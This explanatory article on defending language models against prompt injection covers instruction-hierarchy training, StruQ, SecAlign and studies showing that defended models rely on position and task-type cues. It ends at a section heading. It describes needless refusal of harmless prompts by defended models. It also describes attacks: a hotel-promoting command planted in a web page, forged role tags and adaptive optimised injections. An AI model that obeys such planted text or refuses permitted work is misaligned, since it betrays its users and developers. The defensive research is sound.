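# Why instruction priority trained into language models gives way to attackers who optimise

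## How language models are trained to rank instructions by source

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Companies now build them into products that read email, search the web and operate other software. The text the model receives therefore comes from several parties: the company that built the product, the person using it, and whoever wrote the pages and messages that the product fetches. Only the company and the user should be able to give the model instructions. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants a command in text that the model should only read, and the model carries it out. *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in the workplace messaging service Slack, where an attacker's post in a public channel could make the built-in assistant leak other people's discussions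 from a private one.

The usual defence inside the model is to train it to rank instructions by source. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, until it obeys trusted parties and ignores commands from anyone else. Under this rule, called the instruction hierarchy, the instruction from the more trusted source takes priority when instructions conflict. Models with this training resist most injections written in advance, but they do much worse against attackers who keep adjusting the injection until it works.

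Suppose a developer builds an assistant that can open web pages and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of every conversation, asking for short and polite answers. A user asks the assistant to summarise a page about ferry times to an island. Someone has inserted a sentence halfway down the page ordering any AI that reads it to drop the summary and recommend a certain hotel. A language model can easily mistake that sentence for a request from the user because of how the text reaches it, whereas a person reading the page aloud to a friend would never think the friend had made the request.

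### One sequence of tokens

The application keeps the conversation as a list of messages and assigns each one a role that identifies its source. The system role is for the developer's instructions, user is for the person's messages, assistant is for the model's own words, and tool is for whatever a browser or other program returns. The ferry page arrives as a tool message. The model takes its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, so a formatting script called the chat template joins the messages end to end. It also inserts role tags, which are reserved tokens that mark where the text of a given role begins or ends.

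Chat formats differ between models. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, compares two models built on the same base. One wraps each user message in a pair of tags, while the other puts a tag naming the speaker before every message. Both would perform much worse with the wrong tags. In the harmony format, which OpenAI designed for its open gpt-oss models, each message begins with a reserved token and the name of the role in ordinary text. A second reserved token marks the start of the content, and a third ends the message. Harmony also splits the system role into a system role for basic settings and a developer role for the developer's instructions. From highest to lowest priority, it ranks the roles system, developer, user, assistant, tool.

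In that format, the ferry conversation starts with the settings and the developer's instructions, followed by the user's request, the assistant's call to the browser, and the text of the page. It ends with an opened but empty assistant message for the model to fill. The hotel sentence is somewhere in the page text, perhaps several hundred tokens after the page's opening tag, and nothing in the sentence itself shows where it came from.

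Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* that roles also attach to whole messages, so every instruction in a message gets the same rank, and that developers fix the set of ranks during training. When the researchers instead wrote up to twelve ranks into the prompt text, GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, strong models in April 2026, got only about 40% of tasks entirely right. Models seem to learn a ranking for a few particular tags more readily than they learn to apply rankings in general.

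The network first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that stands for that token. The embeddings form a matrix $E$ with one row for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ columns, and a token $x$ with index $I_x$ enters the network as the row $E_{[I_x,\cdot]}$. This row doesn't depend on the token's role, so "recommend" gets the same row in a user's request as in the hotel sentence. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) note in *ASIDE* that a conventional model therefore has to infer from context whether to execute a token or merely process it. Vocabulary is little help, because instructions and data mostly use the same words. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in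 the prompts also appeared in the messages, depending on how the text was split into tokens.

After the lookup, the vectors pass through a series of layers, several dozen in a large model. Each layer adds something to every token's vector, and a token's vector at a given layer is called its activation. Each layer includes attention heads. A head scores every earlier token for its relevance to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to blend information from the earlier tokens into the current token's vector. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

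A role tag affects the model only through attention. Attention heads can carry information from the tag to the tokens after it, so by the middle layers the activation for "recommend" may well differ between the user's request and the ferry page. The same heads also carry information about position, wording and the tone of an order. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the result as a model that attends to every token "with the same architectural privilege", whoever wrote it, so any ranking has to come from training.

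### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared language models that give every instruction the same authority to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, even those from strangers. They ranked system messages highest, followed by user messages, the model's own outputs and then tool outputs. Under this scheme, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it fits the intent of the higher-ranked ones. For example, a car-sales bot should agree to speak Spanish when a customer asks, because that fits what the developer wanted. A "misaligned" instruction conflicts with the higher-ranked ones or is unrelated to them. The model should ignore it, or refuse if it can't proceed without following it.

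The training data came largely from other language models. For aligned instructions, the team used what it calls context synthesis. A model splits a request, say for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into separate demands, which are placed at different ranks. The training target is the answer to the undivided request. For misaligned instructions, the team used context ignorance, where the training target is the answer the model would have given if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. For web browsing, the team used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to plant commands in search results, rewarding it when it confused the model under attack. The team then trained the model under attack to give its original answer despite the planted commands. This version treated every command on a web page as misaligned, so the training target for the ferry page is the summary the model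 would have written from a copy without the command.

When the developer asks only for a translation or summary, the model should instead treat a command inside the text as part of the material. In one of OpenAI's examples, the correct output translates the planted command into Spanish. A good ferry summary might therefore leave out the hotel sentence or report that the page contains one, but it must not recommend the hotel.

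OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without the hierarchy data. Robustness rose on every main test, by as much as 63%. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack held out of training, including commands returned by tools other than the browser. The model also refused somewhat more harmless requests built to look like attacks. Wallace and colleagues took the gains on unseen attacks as a sign that the model had internalised the hierarchy. That reading is generous, because nobody had tuned those attacks against the trained model, and the team still expected it to be vulnerable to powerful ones. They also suggested trying special embeddings for messages of different rank.

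OpenAI still trains models to rank instructions by source, but it has changed the method. *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on conversations in which a low-ranked message tries to make the model break a simple high-ranked rule, such as answering only yes or no. The rules are simple so that a short script can check the answers, because a judging model might make mistakes. On an internal test of conflicts between system and user messages, a version of GPT-5 Mini scored 0.95 after this training, up from 0.84.

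### StruQ

Slightly earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had introduced a two-level version called instruction-data separation. It divides the input into instructions, which the model follows, and data, which it reads but never obeys. The paper cites the telephone network as a precedent. The network once sent control signals down the same line as the voice, so a caller with the right toy whistle could make free calls. Phone companies stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel, so that no sound on the voice line could imitate a command.

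StruQ first introduces new reserved tokens as role tags to mark off instruction, data and response. Each token's embedding starts as a copy of the embedding of the ordinary word or symbol it replaces, because fine-tuning alone was not enough to learn a usable embedding from scratch. Fine-tuning then moves the embedding away from that starting point. Next, a filter deletes any text in the data that would turn into a reserved token. It repeats until a pass changes nothing, because a deletion can leave fragments that join into a new tag. An attacker who controls the data can therefore no longer forge a real boundary between data and instruction. Most imitations in ordinary characters still get past the filter, so the model has to learn to disregard them.

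It learns that from the fine-tuning set. Half the samples stay clean, with an instruction, perhaps some data, and the right answer. A quarter carry an extra instruction at the end of the data, borrowed from another sample. The remaining quarter also contain text that makes the original task look finished before the borrowed instruction arrives. Samples that have no data stay clean throughout. The target is always the answer to the trusted instruction, and training minimises

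$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{StruQ}} = -\log p(y_w \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the input, injection included, and $y_w$ is the desired answer.

Training two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to rank instructions by source cut the success rate of hand-written injections from as high as 96% to 2% or less, with almost no loss in the quality of ordinary answers. But when software used the trained models' weights to optimise each injection, 58% of attacks on Llama and 56% on Mistral succeeded.

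### SecAlign and the preference loss

In SecAlign, Chen and colleagues blamed the loss function, which rewards the good answer but has no term for the bad one. This omission hardly matters for a classifier with a handful of labels, because any probability one label gains must come from the few others. But a language model with $V$ tokens has $V^L$ possible answers of length $L$. When training makes the good answer (the ferry summary) more likely, the added probability can come from any of the others, and the bad answer (the hotel recommendation) may lose almost none.

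SecAlign therefore trains on pairs of answers. Each example is a triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$: the input with its injection, the answer to the trusted instruction, and the answer to the injected one. Nobody has to write or judge these by hand. A program takes two samples from a public dataset, adds the instruction of one to the data of the other, and reuses the answers already in the dataset as the good and bad responses. In the ferry case $x$ is the whole conversation, $y_w$ is the summary and $y_l$ is the hotel recommendation. The loss is that of direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method for training a model to prefer one answer over another:

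$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training. The shift $s(y)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$, which SecAlign sets to 0.1, scales the difference.

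For example, suppose the undefended model follows the injected instruction, giving the summary a log-probability of −40 and the recommendation −30. (These values are so low because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.) At the start of training both shifts are 0, so $\sigma(0)$ is one half and the loss is about 0.69. Now suppose training raises the summary to −38 and lowers the recommendation to −60. The input to $\sigma$ becomes $0.1 \times (2 + 30) = 3.2$, and the loss drops to about 0.04. The summary has gone from about 22,000 times less likely than the recommendation to more than three billion times more likely.

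With $\Delta r$ standing for the difference between the two shifts, $s(y_w) - s(y_l)$, the gradient shows where the pressure falls:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,\Delta r)\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

Each training step pushes the log-probability of the summary up and that of the recommendation down with equal weight, and the push weakens as the margin grows. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two, it also falls when both answers become less likely, provided that the recommendation drops further. In SecAlign's measurements on Llama-7B, the average log-probability of the bad answer fell to about −300, compared with −140 under StruQ, while that of the good answer stayed roughly the same.

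Those figures hold for the kind of $x$ that the defender tried. Classical adversarial training, a method from image recognition, has the defender search at every step for the worst input that an attacker could choose:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{x \in C(\hat{x})} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)\right]$$

where $C(\hat{x})$ is the set of inputs an attacker could make from the clean input $\hat{x}$. SecAlign replaces the inner search with two cheap, fixed ways of inserting an instruction, because the optimiser it would need takes over half an hour per example. The hotel's owner is free to look for an $x$ unlike any of those, and nothing in the loss directly limits how likely the recommendation is there. Even so, the training carried over a long way. On Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-8B-Instruct the strongest optimised attack in the paper succeeded 1% and 8% of the time, where StruQ left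 27% and 45%.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, applied the SecAlign recipe to models of up to 109 billion parameters. They found that the original training cut the share of tasks Llama-3.3-70B completed in AgentDojo, a benchmark of work with tools, from 59.8% to 6.2%. One cause was that SecAlign had always put the injection at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last, including the user's own. Meta-SecAlign places about half the injections at the beginning. It also gives untrusted text a separate role and has the undefended model write both answers in each pair, instead of using older answers from a fixed dataset. After Meta-SecAlign training, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks.

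### Measuring attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the injected text asks. Papers count successes differently, so small differences between their reported rates mean little. A reply that summarises the ferry times and then recommends the hotel is a successful attack under Meta-SecAlign's definition, which allows for the model doing both tasks. SecAlign's main test checked only whether the response began with a particular word, so it would have scored an attack as failed if the reply did the user's task first.

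A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the defence it meets. The hotel sentence as it stands is static, but if the hotel's owner keeps rewriting it to beat this particular model, the attack is adaptive. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker can see. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each change to the injected text shifts the probability of the wanted answer, while a black-box attacker sees only outputs. White-box access is realistic for open models, which anyone can download, and serves as a worst case for closed ones.

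Black-box attackers can adapt as well. In StruQ's tests, an attacking language model wrote injections to fit each task and revised them based on the target's replies. It succeeded 9% of the time against the defended Llama and 36% against the defended Mistral. Against the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model, static attacks on one benchmark succeeded 0.5% of the time, while an adaptive white-box attack succeeded 47.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues state that prompt injection is not solved, and stronger adaptive attacks have since got through defences of this kind.

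### What "shallow" means

One explanation for such gaps is that the training is shallow. In an older use of the word, shallow training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in models trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to such requests with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Along the text of a harmful answer, its next-token probabilities differed sharply from those of the base model, which lacked the refusal training, over the opening tokens and much less afterwards. Starting the base model's answer with the beginning of an apology reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

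Later work has weakened that claim as a general rule. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preference pairs in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100, these models suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly, on average, as models given standard training. A model may also detect harm without acting on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the assistant's role tag partway through harmful answers and found that activations at the tag showed the harm far more clearly than activations at the words the model had just written.

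Refusal is also a poor guide to the ferry case, because the summary and the hotel recommendation are both harmless and the model has nothing to refuse. The error lies in which instruction it followed. For prompt injection, "shallow" can mean that the learned rule depends on surface cues such as position, wording or task type, which correlated with a role in the training data without defining it. It can also mean that a small change in activations reverses the rule, whatever cues the rule uses. One model might identify every role correctly and still recommend the hotel after a slight change to its activations. Another might rely entirely on whether the sentence comes last, but so consistently that an attacker could succeed only by moving the sentence. More varied training data would help the second model, but it is much less clear that it would help the first.

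## The surface cues that stand in for the role

A model that ignores every planted command in a test may have learned to tell messages apart by role, or it may only have learned to respond in set ways to certain patterns in the prompt, whichever role contains them. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sets these out as rival hypotheses. The usual benchmarks can't distinguish them, because adversarial text appears only in the untrusted role, in both training and testing. A model that had learned to ignore any sentence telling it to drop its task would ignore these planted commands just as reliably as a model that distinguished roles. Unfamiliar attacks in the test set help only a little, since they still tend to look like attacks.

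If a cue accompanies the role in every training example, a rule based on the cue gives the same answers as a rule based on the role, so the training loss doesn't favour either one. Training will probably settle on whichever rule is easier for the network to compute.

Moving the suspicious text into a trusted role is one way to separate the hypotheses. Wang and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios across ten domains such as finance and law. In each, the system prompt describes an assistant and a kind of request it must decline, and the user then makes such a request. One version adds an instruction to disregard the constraints to the user's message, and the other adds the same instruction to the system prompt. Only the developer, who writes the system prompt, has the authority to lift the restriction, so a model that distinguishes roles should refuse far more often when the instruction comes from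 the user.

GPT-3.5 showed some of this sensitivity before fine-tuning. It refused 100% of the time when the sentence was in the user's message and 74% of the time when it was in the system prompt. After it was fine-tuned on data built to OpenAI's instruction hierarchy recipe, the rates were 99.8% and 99.2%. On a benchmark that only put the sentence in the user's message, the 99.8% would have counted as a success.

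The test was small, with ten sampled answers per prompt, and it used the team's reconstruction of OpenAI's data. A system prompt that contradicts itself also has no single right answer, which may be why even the original model refused so often. Still, if training had taught the model to tell roles apart, the gap between the two versions should have grown, but it almost vanished.

Chen and colleagues found a similar sign when they compared StruQ with BIPIA, a rival defence whose training injections differ in kind from the trusted instructions around them. A simple injection telling the model to disregard its instructions succeeded against BIPIA 5% of the time on BIPIA's own test set and 54% on StruQ's. They suspected that the model had learned to ignore one family of instructions wherever they appeared. StruQ takes its injected instructions from the same dataset as its trusted ones, so that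 their content can't distinguish them.

### Task type

To rule out memorised attacks altogether, Wang and colleagues trained only on harmless text and used attacks only in the test. They used two roles, with system text as instructions and user text as data, so the user message corresponds to the web page in the ferry case. The training set had about 2,300 examples spread over 50 system instructions, such as summarising or translating. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could be read either as material for the task or as requests in their own right. One system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical. When the user's message is "What if humans could live forever?", the correct output is "Hypothetical", not an essay on immortality.

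In the test, the system prompt instructs the model to grant access only if a message contains the right password. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to persuade a model to reveal a secret or let them past a check. Most of the attack sets are meant to extract the system prompt, while the hijacking set is meant to make the model grant access. The table shows the share of attacks that Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted.

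| Attack set | Before fine-tuning | Harmless training data | With role-swapped examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0% | 86% | 94% |
| Tensor Trust extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The model failed on some strangely easy cases, which suggests that it was following familiar kinds of task wherever it found them. In one case, the user's message asked for a grammar check, and the model did the check and granted access in the process. Grammar checking was close to the tasks that had served as system instructions in training. The jump from the first column to the second may therefore not reflect role learning, even though the model had seen no attacks to memorise.

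They tested this by swapping the contents of the system and user messages in their validation examples and changing nothing else. A model that distinguishes roles should then follow the text now in the system message and treat the other text as data. The outputs stayed largely the same. The model had learned which tasks count as instructions, and it kept following them when they appeared in the user message.

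The remedy was to add swapped examples to the training set, whose target answers ignore the instruction now in the user message. Each kind of task then appears in both roles, so the kind of task no longer predicts the role. The third column shows the results, including a 63-point gain on Tensor Trust extraction.

### Position

The retrained model still had a weakness. In both training and testing, the system prompt had contained only the key instruction, the sentence that sets the task. Real system prompts often open with general remarks. A developer might tell the ferry assistant that it is a helpful AI and should value accuracy before describing the job. When Wang and colleagues put harmless sentences like these before the key instruction, the model's resistance to attacks dropped sharply, but it dropped much less when the same sentences came after the instruction.

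To see why, they used a simpler case, in which the system prompt asks for a yes or no and the attack tries to make the reply begin with some other word. This let them compare the model's scores for the three candidate words. With no extra text, the model resisted every attack. The first harmless insertion brought the share of attacks it resisted below 50%, and further sentences lowered that share gradually.

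Extra sentences add meaning as well as distance, so the researchers also changed the distance alone, once with blank filler tokens and once by altering the position numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. In both cases, the further the key instruction was from the start of the text, the less the model treated it as an instruction. Wang and colleagues concluded that the model gives special authority to whatever comes first and treats everything after it alike. That would also explain why a single harmless sentence did so much damage. Because it came first, the developer's real instruction would have had no more authority than the attacker's.

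This model came from a small experiment, and nobody would deploy it as a defence. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for similar cues in Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with StruQ and SecAlign. To test position as a cue, they put two unrelated, harmless multiple-choice questions in one prompt and asked for answers to both. The table shows how often the models left each question unanswered on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge.

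| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues call these refusals, but they counted a refusal whenever they could extract no valid answer, so a model that stopped after the first question would also count. Stopping fits the training better than refusing does, since StruQ and SecAlign train a model to answer one instruction and ignore the other.

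The Llama figures overstate the effect of position. In the Llama prompts, the second question was in the input role, which StruQ and SecAlign reserve for data, so a model that left it unanswered was partly doing as trained. The Mistral prompts put both questions in a single instruction block, so only their order differed. The 89.6% for Mistral with SecAlign is therefore the strongest evidence in the table that position matters. It is also consistent with the finding behind Meta-SecAlign that SecAlign had taught models to ignore whichever instruction came last.

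Meta-SecAlign was meant to fix this by varying where the injection appears. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, tested the released 70-billion-parameter model on prompts in which all the text was trusted. It matched the undefended Llama-3.3-70B on questions asked alone, but did much worse on few-shot prompts, which put worked examples before the real question to show the model what kind of answer to give. With one example, its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 2.0%, compared with 93.7% for the undefended model. With five examples, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 28.4% on MMLU, and from 56.3% to 16.1% on the harder MMLU-Pro. The model often answered one of the examples instead of the question at the end.

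Much the same failure occurred in conversations. Shilov and colleagues built 100 three-turn conversations, with a separate task in each turn and untrusted data in just one. The undefended model completed 97% to 100% of the tasks at every turn. The Meta-SecAlign model completed 43% of the second-turn tasks when the data appeared in that turn, and 75% of the third-turn tasks when the data appeared there. When the data appeared in the first turn, the model completed only 71% of the second-turn tasks and 82% of the third-turn tasks, although those turns contained nothing untrusted.

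In one transcript, the user asks the model to title a video described in the data. The user then asks how two programming languages differ, and the model proposes video titles about programming languages. When the user asks how long it takes to become an accountant, the model proposes titles about that. Both questions come from the user, the most trusted party in the conversation, but the model treats them as material for the earlier task. In the ferry case, a user who asked about hotels after receiving the summary might get a summary of the question.

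These failures leave the user worse off even when there is no attacker. They also reveal a weakness an attacker could exploit, because a rule that favours earlier instructions protects the user only while the user's instruction comes first.

### Trigger words and topics

Li and colleagues also tested for two other cues, but the evidence for these is thinner. For trigger words, they took 113 harmless prompts containing three words common in attacks and asked each model whether the prompt was an injection. Llama with StruQ wrongly flagged 12.4% of them, compared with 0.7% of ordinary harmless prompts. Llama with SecAlign flagged 15.9%, compared with none of the ordinary prompts. Undefended Llama also flagged more of the prompts with trigger words, 7.1% compared with 2.2%, while Mistral with SecAlign flagged none.

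The paper's headline figure for trigger words, an increase of up to 50 points, comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. It flagged 58.5% of the prompts with trigger words, against 9.1% of the ordinary ones. But it still flagged 47.7% with those words deleted, so they account for only about 11 points of the difference. For another filter, ProtectAIv2, deleting them cut the rate from 53.9% to 23.8%. Trigger words clearly affect some filters. It is harder to say whether they affect StruQ and SecAlign much, since a model's verdict on a prompt may differ from what it does when given the prompt as a task.

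The topic test was designed to check whether the trained models do worse on subjects far from their training data. Average accuracy on three sets of science, general knowledge and mathematics questions fell from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign, and from 31.6% to 22.4% for Llama with SecAlign. But the test did not compare these scores with scores on familiar topics. For three of the four trained models, the averages also match those from the two-question prompts, so the test may be measuring the position effect again. That would be consistent with the results of Shilov and colleagues, whose SecAlign-trained Llama scored 84.5% on MMLU questions asked one at a time, the same as the undefended model. Of the three cues, position has by far the best support.

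### What the role tags contribute

The tags define the role, and position and task type are poor guides to it. Wang and colleagues found that training had not taught the model to separate roles by their tags. When they put harmless sentences before the key instruction, the model treated the text on both sides of the user tag alike, even though the tag still separated that instruction from the attack.

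Wang and colleagues suggest that the tags are a weak signal in the ordinary prompt format. Models see very little text with such tags in pre-training, the first phase, in which they learn from ordinary documents. By the end of it, though, they are very good at picking out the first tokens of a text, because many attention heads put a large share of their weight there. This explanation is a guess, but the researchers did test the obvious fix of also training the tags' embeddings. Llama's resistance to the four attack sets went from 90% to 93%, 86% to 89%, 33% to 35%, and 33% to 32%. Google's Gemma model improved on only one set, from 70% to 75%.

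In StruQ, however, the exact tags matter a great deal. Chen and colleagues tried injections with near-miss tags, which differed from the real ones in details such as capital letters, spacing or a spelling mistake. Against undefended models, these worked 61% to 93% of the time, about as well as the real tags in most cases. After StruQ training, they worked 0% to 1% of the time. Only the filter keeps the real tags from reaching the model. Chen and colleagues say those tags would still work if they got through, but give no figure for this.

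Chen and colleagues credit the reserved tokens for this result, but another of their experiments suggests that the training was mostly responsible. When they kept the filter but wrote the tags in ordinary text, attacks using near-miss tags still succeeded no more than 1% of the time. A quarter of StruQ's training examples pair an injection with imitation tags, so the model is trained extensively to ignore fake boundaries. The model in Wang's experiments had no such training.

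How the model is trained seems to matter. In a separate trial, Chen and colleagues replaced the real tags in some examples with fake ones and trained the model to reject the whole prompt. Although this addresses the tags more directly than StruQ does, the model began rejecting harmless prompts, and the best hand-written attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 41% with no defence.

None of these experiments shows how much a tag's power comes from its reserved token and how much from the text of the tag. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, separated the two. If an attacker types the characters of a role tag into a web page, the software that runs the model can pass them on as the single reserved token or as a string of ordinary fragments. A person reading the log would see the same text either way. Splitting the tag does make the input a few tokens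 longer, so the control condition keeps the reserved token and splits ordinary words elsewhere until the lengths match. The measure is

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{reserved, matched length}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{fragments}},$$

where ASR is the attack success rate.

On three of the four open models in the main test, $\Delta$ was between 39 and 66 points. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, forged tags succeeded 97.8% of the time when encoded as reserved tokens and 39.7% when split into fragments. An injection that just named the roles in plain words did better than the fragments, succeeding 51.6% of the time. On Qwen3-8B, $\Delta$ was only 8.1 points in one type of attack and 0.5 in the other, because the model could usually recognise a forged turn from the text alone. It did so by reasoning before it acted, and suppressing that reasoning raised $\Delta$ from 8.1 points to 50.

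Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, strengthens this response. In all three pairs of models that Zhan and colleagues compared, the tuned version favoured the reserved token more than its base model did. But the models seem to respond more to a general signal that a new turn has begun than to which role is speaking. On Llama and Qwen, replacing the token's embedding with that of an unrelated reserved token left the attack at or near full strength. On Llama, replacing it with the embedding of the nearest ordinary token did the same.

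The test results are consistent with each other if tags are better at granting authority than at withholding it. A forged tag just before an injected command can make the command look like a fresh instruction. A genuine tag before the ferry page does much less to mark the hotel sentence, hundreds of tokens later, as text to read but not obey. The SecAlign failures also suggest that tags affect the model's behaviour, since putting each worked example in its own pair of user and assistant messages raised Meta-SecAlign's MMLU accuracy from 28.4% to 81.7%. This account is an inference, but part of it can be tested directly. Zhan and colleagues propose running their comparison on StruQ and SecAlign models to see whether those defences reduce the power of the reserved tokens or only that of the cues around them.

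In the meantime, much depends on the filter. Hugging Face's software has an option that turns reserved tokens in untrusted text into ordinary fragments, but it covers only the tokens that a model's settings declare as special. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the site and found that in 255 of them the option does not convert the tokens that mark tool calls and tool output. The ferry page reaches the model as tool output.

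### Whether more varied data is enough

Each cue arguably comes from a gap in the training data that developers can fill. The role-swapped examples filled the gap for task type. Wang and colleagues also found that the position cue weakened when they trained on system prompts with general remarks before the key instruction. Li and colleagues suggest adding harmless examples that look like attacks.

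OpenAI has tried this on a larger scale, using reinforcement learning on simple, checkable rules. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe the training dataset in *IH-Challenge*. They worried that the model would learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, so they varied the tasks and included some that penalise needless refusal. In one, the system prompt gives a password and says it isn't confidential. A user then makes a permitted request worded to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

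Without these tasks, the model's score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. Its average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957. Anyone who looked only at robustness would therefore have picked the model with the shortcut, the same problem that Wang and colleagues found in ordinary benchmarks.

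With the full dataset, GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 evaluations rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the gains extended to kinds of conflict not covered in training. This is the best evidence that varied data teaches more than a list of cues. To pass the password tasks, a model has to consider what the trusted message permits, which the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 seemed unable to do. However, while scores rose on conflicts between system and user messages, they stayed at 0.86 on those between system and developer messages. If the model had learned the ranking itself, those scores would probably have risen too. Guo and colleagues also didn't swap the contents of two roles, so their results can't show whether the model identifies a trusted message by its tag or by its usual place and style.

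Wang and colleagues expect new shortcuts to emerge in any training set-up, so developers who remove one cue at a time would never finish. In their own work, the data that removed the task-type cue left a model that relied on position. Similarly, a fix for SecAlign's habit of ignoring the last instruction produced a model that kept returning to earlier ones, probably because its training examples still put the trusted instruction before the data.

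Two such sequences don't prove that the process never ends, and Shilov and colleagues don't call the failures they found inevitable. They say more diverse data may well reduce them. But they also trained their own defence, which adjusts only attention, on the same kind of preference pairs. It scored 82.4% on the five-example MMLU test, while Meta-SecAlign scored 28.4%. So the shortcuts a model picks up depend on which parts of the network the training can change, as well as on the data. Wang and colleagues drew a related lesson and tried to strengthen the role signal itself by widening the gap in position numbers between system and user text.

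The main security problem with patching the data is that developers can only vary the cues they have thought of, while an attacker needs to find just one they missed. It is also hard to tell from a model's behaviour what a patch has changed. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) points out that behavioural tests don't show whether a model mistakes who is speaking or recognises the speaker and obeys anyway, and that distinguishing the two requires looking at its activations.

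## How the model represents who is speaking

A model that misidentifies who is speaking needs a different fix from one that identifies the speaker correctly but obeys it anyway. Marking more clearly where each piece of text came from could help if the model represents the hotel sentence as something the user said, but would do little if the model already represents it as part of a web page, because the model then has the information and fails to use it.

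In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell examined models' activations and concluded that the fault is mostly one of perception. They argue that models identify a speaker by how the text sounds, so text that sounds like the user gets the user's authority. They call this role confusion. Saying that a model "perceives" text as the user's is shorthand for saying that the text's activations resemble those that user tags produce.

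### Role probes

They use a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the model's activations. If the probe were trained on real conversations with every token labelled by role, it could learn to detect requests instead of user tags, because text in user tags also tends to sound like a request.

The team used text that belongs to no role. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in the tags of five roles in turn: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. (Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and the chat template gives that text its own tags.) This gave about 1,250 sequences and 1.28 million tokens. The wording was identical across roles, and filler text kept the positions comparable, so the probe could distinguish the roles only by their tags. The team also left out the activations of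 the tags themselves, so the probe had to learn how a tag changes the activations of the words inside it.

For a token $t$ with activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$, the probe assigns each role $r$ the probability

$$P_\ell(r \mid h_{\ell,t}) = \frac{\exp(w_{\ell,r}\cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r})}{\sum_{r'}\exp(w_{\ell,r'}\cdot h_{\ell,t} + b_{\ell,r'})}.$$

Training the probe fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ for each role at each layer, and leaves the language model unchanged. A role scores highly when the activation points in the direction that the role's tags shift the activations of ordinary text. Ye and colleagues call the probe's probability for the user role "userness" and its probability for the tool role "toolness". They accepted a probe only if it also worked on real, correctly tagged conversations, which were not used in its training.

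### One conversation with three sets of tags

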